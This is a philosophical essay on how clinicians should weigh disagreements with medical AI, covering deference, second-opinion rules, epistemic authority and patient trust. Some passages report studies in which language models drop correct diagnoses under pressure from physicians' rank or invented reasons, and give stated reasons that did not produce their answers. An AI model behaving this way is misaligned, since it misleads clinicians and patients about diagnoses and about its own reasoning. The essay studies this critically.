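Clinicians encounter facts that an AI lacks. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in the meetings where cancer specialists plan treatment together, describes teams that overruled recommendations based on guidelines because of other illnesses, earlier toxic reactions or the patient's preferences, none of which the AI had been given. Illnesses and toxic reactions can change the forecast of how the patient will fare, while a preference changes only what the team should do. The review also warns that, because teams make mistakes, whether an AI agrees with the team does not determine whether it is right.

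The clinician can sometimes give the missing fact to the AI and ask for a new assessment, as Lange suggests, instead of weighing it alone. This is easy with a language model, but the clinician must be careful about what else they reveal. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes experiments in which a model first diagnosed a case correctly and was then opposed by one physician, three physicians who agreed with each other, or a hospital review committee. In some versions, the physician supported a wrong answer with a plausible but invented view of the case. If models are persuaded as easily as the title suggests, a model may simply repeat any diagnosis the clinician mentions. It would be safer to supply the new fact without the diagnosis.

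### The danger of self-serving exceptions

Preemptionists can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that doctors will apply it well. Doctors at the bedside don't know the likelihood ratio of a particular fact, so they must guess it. Because they have already committed to a diagnosis, they will be tempted to guess high.

There is some evidence of this temptation. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports interviews in which cardiologists said they would trust or rely on the AI if it confirmed their own view. A doctor who accepted the AI's verdicts only when they matched the doctor's own would get 800 of the 1,000 patients right, the same number as without the AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis were right in only 33 of 104 cases. The AI was not necessarily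 right in the other 71, because the clinician and the AI can both be wrong when there are more than two possible diagnoses.

The reply is a good argument against letting clinicians weigh the AI's verdict as they see fit. It does not show that the missing facts are irrelevant to what the doctor should believe, and a preemptionist who ignored the contrast injection would also be making a mistake. A hospital could try to avoid both errors by listing in advance the facts that justify overruling the AI, limited to those that have proved strong enough in past disagreements. Clinicians would then follow the AI except when a listed fact was present. The list would rest on the total evidence view, but a clinician using it would behave much like a preemptionist. The list would miss rare facts that nobody had thought to include, and broken legs are often such facts.

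### Asking a second physician

A hospital could let clinicians defer to the AI, let them overrule it, or call in another human. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, defend a "rule of disagreement". If an AI's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge, another physician must give an opinion. If the AI agrees with the physician, the rule requires no further step.

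Kempt and Nagel start from how second opinions work among humans. A patient or physician may ask for one, or an institution may require one, as in German breast cancer screening. Kempt and Nagel treat the two physicians as peers whose opinions deserve equal weight. If the physicians disagree, the one in charge must not simply dismiss the other's diagnosis, but they can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree that they need more evidence.

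An AI can't take part in this exchange. It may show which features influenced its output, but Kempt and Nagel think the physician then has to interpret those features as reasons. The physician also can't change the system's output by arguing with it. They could adjust its settings until the answer looked sensible, but that would defeat the purpose of a check. So the physician has a diagnosis they can neither confirm nor refute, and they still have to justify whatever they decide. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) shows how heavy that burden can be in a routine case. An endocrinologist judges a lump in the thyroid to be a harmless cyst, but an AI marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care, while overruling it means documenting and justifying the decision not to take a biopsy.

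Kempt and Nagel wrote before clinicians could argue with language models. Such a model does respond to a physician's reasons, but if it also responds to invented reasons and to rank, the physician learns little when it changes its answer.

They anticipate the objection that the physician should follow the AI if it is more accurate. They answer that a record of accuracy is a "global" argument that does not apply to a specific disagreement, and that using it would decide the disagreement without resolving it. This seems wrong as a claim about what the doctor should believe. The odds of 2.25 to 1 come from disagreements, and a doctor who knows nothing else about the case has every reason to use them. Forecasts for individual patients nearly always rest on what happened to other patients.

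Kempt and Nagel also compare the AI to a dead colleague. In their example, a physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis, then dies before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel hold that the physician may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But the colleague's death does not make the diagnosis less likely to be correct. If the comparison works, it supports a professional duty to find someone who can take responsibility for the diagnosis, but it does not change the physician's epistemic duty.

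Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that the rule has drawbacks. It gives up some of the AI's speed and assumes that doctors are available. Where there are none, Kempt and Nagel think the need for care outweighs their concern about responsibility. Physicians might also look at the AI's answer first and then fit their own diagnosis to it. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel suggest that hospitals could use systems that respond only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis.

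Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A physician and an AI may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. They argue that if disagreement calls for consulting another physician, agreement does too, and then the AI saves no time.

They are right that agreement proves nothing, but the doctor is more likely to be wrong when the AI disagrees. In the worked example, the doctor and the AI agree about 740 patients and are both wrong about 20 of them, or under 3%. When they disagree, the doctor is wrong 69% of the time. A hospital with a limited number of second readers should clearly assign them to the disagreements. But if the doctor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, more errors will occur in cases where they agree, and Kempt and Nagel's rule won't detect them.

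### When the second physician is also less accurate than the AI

The worked example shows that asking a second doctor can be useful even if the AI is more accurate than any available human. Suppose a second doctor reads and decides each of the 260 disputed cases. If this doctor is as accurate as the first and makes errors independently of both the first doctor and the AI, they will be right in 80% of the disputed cases, or 208 of them.

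| How the hospital settles disagreements | Correct verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The first doctor's verdict stands | 800 |
| The AI's verdict stands | 900 |
| A second doctor decides and is right in 80% of disagreements | 928 |
| A second doctor decides and is right in 60% of disagreements | 876 |

Consulting the second doctor gives better results than always following the AI, even though the doctor is less accurate than the AI. The AI is right for 90% of all patients but only 69% of the time in the disagreements, so the second doctor only has to beat 69%. Equivalently, an independent opinion that is right 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 4, which is more than the 2.25 needed to overturn the AI's verdict. If "comparably reliable" means nearly as accurate as the AI, Lange's condition about conflicting authorities is therefore too strict.

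The assumption of independence matters a great deal because disputed cases are likely to be hard, and the feature of the scan that misled the first doctor may mislead the second. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* compared AI systems with anaesthetists who graded patients' fitness before surgery, and found that the AI and the anaesthetists disagreed mainly over cases on which the anaesthetists were also divided. It used the anaesthetists' most common answer for the comparison, so it does not show how often a second anaesthetist would have been correct. But it suggests that a doctor's overall accuracy will be a poor guide to their accuracy in disputed cases.

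If the second doctor is right in only 60% of disagreements, the hospital would do better to follow the AI, even when both doctors disagree with it. Of the 120 cases in which the second doctor sided with the first, the AI would be right in 72 and the doctors in 48.

Few studies have directly measured how accurate second readers are in such cases. In the comparison of three commercial algorithms mentioned earlier, the second radiologist caught 67% of the flagged bleeds that the first had missed. That is about the rate needed, but it does not show how often a second radiologist would correctly reject an AI's false alarm.

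A hospital can make the second opinion more independent by hiding the first two verdicts. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) similarly recommends that, when a team of AI agents discusses a case, clinicians count a later agent's agreement as assurance only if that agent has re-examined the source material and added something. By the same standard, a consultant who glances at the screen and agrees with a colleague has not given a second opinion.

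The rule also takes time. In the example, it adds 260 readings and produces 28 more correct verdicts than following the AI would. Where two physicians already read every scan, it would instead save 740 readings. Berz notes that review by a second physician takes considerable resources and may itself introduce subjectivity. Berz also considers letting the patient settle the disagreement, but doubts that patients can fairly be asked to choose between a clinician and an AI when they cannot assess either.

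So the second-opinion rule can still make sense when the AI is more accurate than clinicians, but only where the second reader does well enough on disputed cases. A hospital would have to measure the second reader's accuracy on those cases, and could then also find out which kinds of disagreement deserve a second reading and which it should settle in the AI's favour.

### Dr Parker's disagreement

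Pozzi and colleagues reject all three ways of settling disagreements as general rules. They test each one on the elderly patient with a small clot in the lung. Dr Parker prefers monitoring, while the AI, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. In their story, PE-TER has been in routine use for over five years, and its recommendations are about as good as human clinicians'.

Pozzi and colleagues argue against deference because researchers often exaggerate the accuracy of medical AI, and because performance alone does not make a system an expert. The AI, PE-TER, can compare the patient with many similar ones, but the clinician, Dr Parker, can see that the patient is stable and hear their fears about the treatment. Deference would waste the clinician's information, along with the trained intuition from years of practice. Bjerring and Busch allow that know-how might excuse a clinician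 from following the AI, but Pozzi and colleagues object that this still treats know-how as an inferior resource that the clinician has to defend.

Their example does not quite apply to Bjerring and Busch's claim, which is only that clinicians should follow a superior system. PE-TER is not superior to Dr Parker, and the two disagree about treatment, not about whether there is a clot.

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the systems' output, and the World Health Organization wants clinicians to be able to override AI decisions, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that neither provision tells a clinician when to do so. A person may overrule a reliable system simply because they dislike machines. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, which seriously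 injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They admit that comparable medical cases are poorly documented. Their criticism is fair, but giving clinicians the power to overrule the AI does not mean they should use it whenever they disagree, and hardly anyone proposes that they should.

Treatment for a clot works only if it is prompt, and a second opinion might delay it. The new physician might also recommend a third option to Dr Parker, such as drugs that dissolve clots. Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnoses, where a yes-or-no question has no third answer. The worry about delay applies to diagnoses too, though a second reading of a scan may take only minutes.

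### Sorting disagreements by kind

Pozzi and colleagues think the three approaches mistakenly assume that the side with more authority must win a disagreement, and that agreement is always safe. They would instead start by asking what the disagreement is about.

PE-TER and Dr Parker may disagree because they have different evidence. If PE-TER has only the scan and Dr Parker has also seen the patient, Dr Parker can consider what difference the information PE-TER lacks would make. They may instead have the same evidence and weigh it differently. Both might have the record of the patient's old bleeds, but PE-TER might treat them as a minor risk and Dr Parker as a serious one. Or the disagreement may be about values. A full dose guards against the clot and monitoring guards against a bleed, so each recommendation is cautious about a different harm. It seems the patient should have a say in that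 choice.

Once the disagreement is explicit, Dr Parker can do more than follow or reject PE-TER's recommendation. She might repeat a test, consult a different specialist or change the dose. In Pozzi and colleagues' account, she could choose a short course of blood thinners, which she would not have considered without the AI's recommendation. They also think the disagreement gives her a new duty to be open with the patient about the clot.

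The short course may be a good idea, but not merely because it lies between the two recommendations. If the patient needs a full dose, a short course may fail to prevent another clot, and if they need none, it exposes them to a needless risk of bleeding. Whether it is the best choice depends on the same facts that were at issue in Dr Parker's disagreement with PE-TER.

Clinicians may also find it hard to tell which kind of disagreement they are having. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the more kinds of evidence a system can process, the harder it is for a clinician to see how it weighed them. Sorting disagreements by kind also does not help much in the head-scan case. The physician and the detector have the same image, both are presumably meant to find bleeds, and one of them has misread it. A physician who has found no missing fact and no difference in values still has to decide what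 to believe, and must then rely mostly on how likely each is to be right.

Sorting disagreements is more useful when a factual disagreement comes with a difficult choice. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose physician suspects a stomach or bowel problem and suggests an outpatient appointment, while an AI reports a high probability of a heart problem and advises admission. Pozzi and Jongsma ask which disagreements clinicians need to resolve, and whether they should tell the patient. The physician in this case might not need to settle who is right before acting. Even if they think the AI is probably mistaken, a one-in-five chance of a serious heart condition could justify keeping the patient in for tests.

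### Designing AI to show its limits

Clinicians could apply Lange's conditions, or sort disagreements by kind, more easily if AI systems showed the limits of their recommendations. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma propose this as a design aim, which they call epistemic humility, the readiness to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge. They do not think a machine can have virtues, but designers can make one that displays how uncertain its predictions are, flags missing patient data, or prompts the clinician to justify their own judgement. It could also mark a "scope boundary" where a recommendation depends on information only the patient can supply, such as their experience of an earlier treatment.

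A warning that the detector had no information about contrast injections would prompt the physician with the head scan to check whether the patient had received one. A well-calibrated probability would also help, because the odds of 2.25 to 1 are an average over disagreements in which the AI's confidence was very high and others in which it was barely above chance. A physician who could tell these apart would know when modest evidence was enough to overrule the AI.

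Starke and colleagues want clinicians to treat disagreement with an AI as a sign of uncertainty rather than error, and to reconsider the assumptions on both sides. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, disagreement is a sign of both, since either the clinician or the AI must be wrong. Starke and colleagues add that humility is useful only in a system that performs well, and that a system that reports low confidence when the evidence is very strong also misleads its users. If a bleed detector attached the same warning of uncertainty to every scan, physicians would soon stop reading it.

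## The view that AI cannot be a medical authority

Preemptionists and Lange agree that a sufficiently accurate AI could be an epistemic authority, but disagree about what a clinician should then do with their own reasons. Other philosophers deny that accuracy can make a machine an epistemic authority. If they are right, this undermines the first premise of Bjerring and Busch's argument, that practitioners should treat the better source as an expert.

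### Accuracy without understanding

Suppose a medical student who would score 80% on an exam gets a leaked answer sheet that is 95% correct. Nobody would call the sheet an expert on medicine, because it is useless for any question that is not on the exam. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who makes a similar point about people. On his account, expertise requires both accurate information and the capacity to use it to find true answers to new questions.

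A trained AI does better than the answer sheet because it can classify scans that were not in its training data. But a bleed detector only classifies scans by whether they show a bleed. It can't work out whether an injection of contrast dye would explain a bright patch, or what else to look for if there is no bleed.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, make a general argument from virtue epistemology, which assesses knowers by their intellectual abilities and character. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and intellectual abilities that these systems do not show. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, explain that by understanding, Ferrario and colleagues mean the ability to recognise that a thing is true, appreciate why its truth matters, and act on it. A bleed detector, by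 contrast, gives the same output for the same scan whether the patient is dying or the scan comes from an old test set.

This account plausibly describes what people admire in experts, but someone who wants a correct diagnosis may not need all of it. A radiologist who no longer cared what the scans meant for anyone would still be worth listening to if their error rate stayed low. Strict definitions of expertise also exclude many people. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* identifies experts by their ability to advance their discipline, not by their ability to inform laypeople. Many good general practitioners would probably fail that test, yet their patients have good reason to believe their diagnoses.

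Ferrario and colleagues still accept that AI can hold "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a summary from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich. They also argue that when a person successfully appropriates an AI system, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. This adapts Croce's argument, in *For a Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, that a collective body can have an authority that is not just the sum of its members'. On this view, a general practitioner might have an obligation to defer to a radiologist working with a bleed detector, but nobody would have an obligation to defer to the detector alone.

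The idea fits the pulmonary embolism study, in which radiologists and the AI did best together. But it doesn't help a radiologist who disagrees with the detector, because there is no hybrid verdict until the radiologist decides what to believe. Appropriating a system successfully presumably includes knowing when to accept its output, which is what the radiologist wants to find out.

### Causes and correlations

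Kerasidou and Kerasidou base their case on the kind of knowledge an AI can offer, rather than on the kind of agent it is. They argue that AI finds correlations, while the aim of medicine is to find causes.

One argument that AI cannot be a medical authority starts from Dylan Popowicz's account of medical authority in *Doctor Knows Best* (2021). Popowicz holds that authority ultimately belongs to a practice, not to a person. On this account, doctors are authorities because they know how to carry out a method of inquiry that is good at reaching the truth. They serve patients mainly by helping them see what counts as a good reason, how strong the evidence is, and how to go about answering a question. Popowicz therefore thinks medicine is poorly suited to preemption, in which the patient simply takes over the doctor's belief, because the right treatment for a particular patient depends partly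 on what that patient values.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou then compare the methods of medicine and machine learning. Medicine uses empirical data to form and test hypotheses, and aims at general truths about causes. Machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data without needing a prior theory, and its findings hold only for the setting the data came from. Because the methods differ, they argue, an AI's output does not carry the authority of medicine's method. They conclude that until medicine itself changes, AI should be one more tool under the authority of medical practice.

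One objection is that doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium without knowing why they work, a comparison the philosopher Alex London has made. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine tries to close these gaps, for example by running randomised controlled trials, rather than merely accepting them. They argue that accepting something just because it works would mean acting on pragmatic rather than epistemic reasons.

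I don't think this reply succeeds.

A randomised trial can show that a drug causes patients to improve without showing the mechanism. By Kerasidou and Kerasidou's own account, evidence-based medicine ranks such trials at the top of its hierarchy of evidence and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom. A hospital could run the same kind of trial on a bleed detector, to test whether using it causes doctors to miss fewer bleeds. If authority comes from a good method of inquiry, a detector that passed the trial should gain some authority. A verdict that is very likely to be true also has an epistemic merit, even if it lacks others.

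The argument also applies poorly to many diagnoses. A radiologist can often tell whether a scan shows blood without knowing why the patient bled. The difference between correlation and cause matters much more when a doctor asks what will happen if they intervene.

Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient who has asthma to intensive care, where 5% of them die. It treats its other pneumonia patients on ordinary wards, where 10% die. If the patients with asthma went to ordinary wards too, 20% of them would die. A risk predictor trained on the hospital's records would estimate that patients with asthma have half the risk of the others. This is correct under current care, but a doctor who kept these patients out of intensive care because of it would raise their risk of death from 5% to 20%.

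Kerasidou and Kerasidou have a good reason not to let a predictive system decide treatment. Their case against following it on matters of fact is weaker, except where the fact is causal, such as whether a drug caused a patient's rash.

### What an output leaves open

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023), the philosopher Sune Holm points out that reasoning about what to do needs premises about what matters as well as premises about the facts. Holm's example is a patient called Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would end an activity she cares about or because her religion forbids it. An AI's statistical output can't supply premises about what matters to her, however accurate it is, so it can't determine the right decision for her. Holm therefore thinks it misleading to describe AI as "better than experts" in a clinical setting. The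 clinician has to fit the output into a fuller picture of the patient and be able to justify the resulting decision.

An AI's output doesn't contain Hannah's values, but neither do the reports of human specialists, and nobody infers that her doctor is free to disbelieve a radiologist's report for that reason. Holm concedes that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough to justify deferring to an AI, and asks for more than accuracy mainly where clinician and patient are meant to decide together.

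Holm's argument helps to show, though, that values do enter some verdicts. A detector that gives a yes-or-no flag needs a threshold. Its designers might set it to flag every scan with at least a 10% chance of a bleed, because they think a missed bleed is much worse than a false alarm. A physician could fully accept the 10% estimate and still not believe that there is a bleed, without rejecting any of the system's findings about the patient. A duty to follow the AI is therefore easier to defend when it gives a well-calibrated probability than when it gives a flag.

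### Authority as a function

Defenders of AI authority can answer Ferrario and colleagues by disputing what authority requires. Lange distinguishes accounts on which an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements from functional accounts, on which it need only be better placed to provide knowledge. Lange argues that some AI systems plainly serve as authorities even though they seem to fail the first kind of account, so the accounts that require beliefs must be wrong. This argument will not persuade anyone who does not already accept that some AI systems are authorities.

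Lange favours a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger that has elements of both. Roughly, a source is an authority for someone, in some domain and relative to some goal, if that person correctly believes that the source, thanks to its substantially better position, is able and prepared to help them reach the goal. "Prepared" suggests a willingness that a bleed detector doesn't have. Jäger's handbook article *Epistemic Authority* also describes authority as something we ascribe to people.

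The most useful part of the definition is its mention of a goal. Jäger counts both true belief and understanding among the things an authority may be well placed to have. If being "prepared" to help requires no mental state, a detector could be an authority for a physician who wants a true belief about the scan, though not for one who wants to understand the patient's illness. In that case, Ferrario and colleagues may disagree with their opponents less than they appear to.

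According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Rico Hauswald defines an authority more broadly, as anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that one should believe it. Bell objects that this definition makes tree rings authorities on the ages of trees, and so reduces authority to reliability. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, say that comparing AI with experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also see no need to choose between calling AI a scientific instrument and calling it an expert.

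Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, which does not require settling what authority is. On this view, a clinician can be justified in believing an AI's output because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can see how the process works. Testing, validation and oversight provide evidence of reliability. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* responds that producing reliable outputs is not the same as having authority. Durán and Jongsma could agree, since they can hold that a belief is justified without calling its source an authority.

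A harder problem for reliabilism is that one output belongs to many processes. When a detector flags a child's head scan taken with contrast dye, it is classifying a head scan, a child's head scan, and a scan with contrast dye. It might be right 95% of the time on head scans but 60% of the time on scans with contrast dye. Funer makes the related point that medical statistics never fully describe an individual patient. Physicians use their background knowledge to narrow the gap between the statistics and the patient. They need to know which of the detector's error rates applies to this child, but they can find that out without knowing how the detector works internally.

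### Does the duty need an authority?

Tree rings have no authority over anyone, but a forester estimating a tree's age should rely on them over a guess based on the width of the trunk. Likewise, although a blood test has no understanding, the doctor in Bjerring and Busch's example should rely on the better one.

Their first premise can therefore stand without the words "treat it as an expert". In the worked example, the odds that the AI is right when it and the doctor disagree are the same whether the doctor thinks of it as an authority, an instrument or half of a hybrid agent. Denying that AI is an authority mostly renames the epistemic duty and does little to refute it.

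Some clinicians already seem to think of AI as an instrument. Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024), in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, studied the views of obstetricians and midwives on AI that interprets cardiotocography, the monitoring of a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions. These clinicians would include a reliable system in their decision-making, but did not regard it as an epistemic authority. Dlugatch and colleagues reason that regarding it as one would require clinicians to be prepared to change their beliefs because of what it reported. But relying on an instrument requires that too, since a midwife who would never change their mind because of a monitor has no reason to look at it.

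Denying that AI can be a medical authority does limit clinicians' duty to follow it. Experts in Popowicz's sense can tell others what counts as good evidence and which questions to ask. If AI lacks that authority, clinicians remain responsible for deciding how to test a system and which patients the results apply to. They also have no duty to accept its recommendation about what to do for Hannah.

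It is less clear that denying AI can be a medical authority defeats preemption, the view that an authority's decision replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The decision of Raz's arbitrator can do this partly because the arbitrator has considered both parties' reasons, which an AI system that detects bleeds does not do. But the track-record argument, that people do better by deferring to a more accurate source than by weighing its output against their own judgment, applies to instruments as well as experts.

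The professional duty may change more. A clinician who adopts a specialist's diagnosis can ask the specialist to defend it, but a clinician who adopts an instrument's reading has to defend it alone. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that most authors expect physicians to keep their epistemic authority and remain responsible for what they do. A physician can be responsible for a diagnosis and still have a duty to rely on the best instrument in making it.

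Bell doubts that there is any fact about what an epistemic authority is, since philosophers devised the category for their own theoretical purposes. Bell suggests reasoning about an AI as if it were a human giving testimony, and checking for each question whether the differences between the AI and a human matter. Track record matters when deciding which of two sources to believe, but an AI's lack of beliefs does not. The fact that an AI has nothing to lose by being wrong probably matters a good deal when deciding whom to blame. This approach seems more useful than a single answer to whether AI can be an authority.

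### Systems that state their reasons

It is harder to deny understanding to a language model than to a system that returns only a label, because a language model can explain how contrast dye comes to look like blood, describe the mechanism of a disease, and take Hannah's wishes into account if someone enters them. *Experts or Authorities?* (2023), an earlier working paper by Ferrario and colleagues, suggested that AI might one day have a form of epistemic authority because of language models. The abstract of the published version omits that suggestion, and IBME summarises the final position as saying that even language models cannot be experts.

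Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues also think the appearance of understanding is misleading. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they argue that language models produce text that is often indistinguishable from human judgement, but through a process that isn't judgement. They list seven differences between humans and language models, including how each deals with causes and monitors its own thinking. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) replies that the comparison assumes much of its conclusion, because it credits the human with a body, a society and institutions but reduces the machine to the part that generates text. The objection is fair in medicine, where a radiologist would also do worse without colleagues, guidelines or follow-up scans.

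*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) more readily treats these systems as agents, and says they should be competent, falsifiable and epistemically virtuous in how they behave. A clinician could look for all three qualities without first settling whether the system understands anything.

A model's stated reasons can show that it judged well only if they are the reasons that produced its answer. Holm describes how explanations in older systems can fall short of this. A heat map shows which areas of a scan influenced the output, but not what about those areas mattered, so clinicians tend to assume that it was whatever they noticed themselves. Adding text can fill that gap. But critics of such explanations also worry that, because software generates them after the event, they may have little to do with how the system reached its output. This worry applies as much to fluent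 text as to heat maps.

Holm answers that a simplified explanation can still be a real one. The ideal gas law is not exactly true of any gas, but it helps people understand how gases behave. Holm recognises that explanations of AI would have to meet the standards that such scientific models have met. The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that common techniques for explaining individual predictions do not by themselves establish biological mechanisms or causes. These explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how clinicians interpret them.

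Indirect evidence suggests that a language model's answer does not always follow from its reasons. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested how models respond when someone endorses one of the possible answers to a question. Endorsements influenced the models more when the endorser appeared more expert. When the endorsed answer was wrong, the loss of accuracy grew from about 2 to about 36 percentage points as the endorser's apparent expertise rose. Models that reason before answering were also susceptible, and the models became more confident in errors that a high-ranking source had endorsed.

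A physician might mention to a model that the head of radiology suspects a bleed, and the model might then agree but cite only the patient's symptoms. If the radiologist's opinion changed the answer, the explanation leaves out part of the reason for it, and the physician can't tell that from reading the explanation. The experiment shows how this could happen, but not how often it does.

A model's stated reasons can be useful even when they did not produce its answer. If a model attributes a patient's confusion to a new drug, the clinician can look up the drug's side effects, check when the patient started taking it, and judge the reason on that evidence. But a clinician who accepts a diagnosis after checking the reasons is no longer deferring, so the explanation reduces the need to treat the model as an authority and does not make it one.

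Checking the reasons is not enough when a clinician needs to know whether the system has already allowed for some fact, such as the contrast injection. An explanation can mention the injection even if it did not affect the answer, or omit it even if it did. It would be more informative to run the model on the same case several times with the injection and several times without it, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

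## Objections from patients' trust and informed choice

Some critics think that patients lose something when doctors follow AI, even if the diagnosis is correct. Hatherley argues that they lose a relationship of trust, while Bjerring and Busch argue that they lose the chance to make an informed choice. Neither objection is a reason to think that the AI is wrong, so the epistemic duty is unaffected. But both bear on the professional duty, because clinicians owe their patients more than an accurate diagnosis.

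### Trust and reliance

Hatherley accepts that doctors will have to defer to AI systems that outperform them, but argues that this would leave only "shallow" trust in medicine. The AI would replace the doctor as the authority on what is wrong with the patient. Patients would then depend on it for important judgements about their health, but they cannot trust an AI in the way they trust their doctors.

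This argument depends on a distinction between trusting someone and merely relying on them, which Hatherley illustrates with two cases. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday and return at seven. He relies on her to do the same next Monday, but it would be odd to say he trusts her to. Brendan has a chronic illness, and his general practitioner, Dr Smith, has helped him through it for 15 years. He trusts her as well as relying on her, and when his pain gets worse, he goes to her confident that she will find some way to relieve it.

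Some philosophers think trust differs from reliance because it depends on the other person's motives. Russell Hardin holds that trusting someone involves believing that they take your interests into account because they are yours. He would not trust a programmed automaton, even one designed to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. Annette Baier describes trust as reliance on someone's goodwill rather than on their dependable habits. Karen Jones adds the expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. An AI has no motives, so it meets none of these conditions.

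Philip Nickel and Krist Vaesen distinguish between predicting that someone will do something and judging that they ought to do it. A patient can blame a doctor who carelessly misdiagnoses them. If an AI's wrong diagnosis kills a patient, people may blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, but it makes no sense to blame the AI itself, and Hatherley compares trusting an AI to trusting the sun to rise.

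Hatherley values trust partly because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment. Reliance on an accurate AI system might produce some of these effects too. A patient could keep taking tablets because the system recommended them, but its accuracy may be less likely to persuade them to admit to a drinking problem.

Hatherley's doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2023), extends the worry to care, empathy, understanding and communication. The thesis argues against the physician Eric Topol, who hopes that AI will free doctors from other work and give them more time with patients. Hatherley and Topol could both be right about different hospitals, since managers could use the time AI saves for longer appointments or for more appointments.

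### Trusting the clinician who relies on the AI

Hatherley's argument is weakest where it moves from the AI's authority over diagnosis to the loss of trust in the doctor. Hatherley concedes that if AI remained a tool like a stethoscope, it would have little effect on trust, because patients would still trust the doctor who interpreted it. In Hatherley's view, a superior AI is different because the doctor has to adopt its diagnosis.

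But Brendan would still have to trust Dr Smith to notice if nobody has tested the system on patients like him, to give it facts it lacks, and to work out with him what to do about the diagnosis. On Hardin's account, he also trusts her to act for his sake. If following the AI gives him the best chance of a correct diagnosis, a doctor who follows it for that reason deserves his trust more than one who ignores it to protect her authority.

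Brendan's trust in Dr Smith would change, because patients trust their doctors' competence as well as their motives, and he would no longer depend on her skill at diagnosis. How much this matters probably depends on how much of her work the AI takes over. According to a Council of Europe report, AI is likely to have little effect on trust if it only complements clinicians who are bound by duties to their patients, but the effect is hard to predict if AI replaces much of their expertise.

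*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports that focus group participants discussing AI in heart care generally said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Many saw the use of AI as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. However, they were talking about AI as an aid, and might feel differently about a doctor who always followed its recommendations.

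Patients can also trust institutions, a kind of trust Hatherley deliberately leaves aside. Few patients meet the radiologist who reads their scan, so they must already trust the hospital to employ a competent one. They could also trust it to choose a good bleed detector. The people who run a hospital can care about patients and answer for their failures, so the hospital could meet the conditions for trust that an AI fails.

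Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies to Hatherley more directly, pointing out that on Mark Coeckelbergh's account, an artificial agent is trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to. Taken literally, this would make a bad detector trustworthy as long as people believed in it. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports a more plausible definition from a panel of international experts, who took trust in AI to mean giving it discretionary power over a particular healthcare task. On this definition, a doctor who lets a detector decide whether there is a bleed trusts it. But the panel also thought that anyone who trusts is open to betrayal, and it is hard to see how a detector could betray anyone.

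Mainz does not insist on a definition of trust, because the main reply is that it matters little whether AI can be trusted. People mostly care whether it is reliable. Mainz compares the complaint that AI can't be trusted to complaining that a vintage sports car doesn't love its owner. This comparison misses part of Hatherley's objection, which is that AI would take over a role from someone capable of goodwill. Still, Mainz is right that reliability can matter more. Few people with a suspected brain bleed would accept a less accurate diagnosis to have a deeper relationship with their radiologist.

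Mainz also denies that trust by itself creates moral obligations. In Mainz's example, a doctor tells a patient that he will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. Both men are Jehovah's Witnesses, and the patient refuses. The patient, whose wife is an atheist, trusts the doctor not to tell her that a transfusion was possible. The doctor stays silent and the patient dies. Mainz finds it implausible that the doctor had a moral obligation to stay silent. Many doctors would disagree, but they would probably appeal to a general duty of confidentiality rather than to this patient's trust. Hatherley doesn't need the claim that trust creates obligations, because an AI can't have obligations from any source.

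### How much reliability matters to patients

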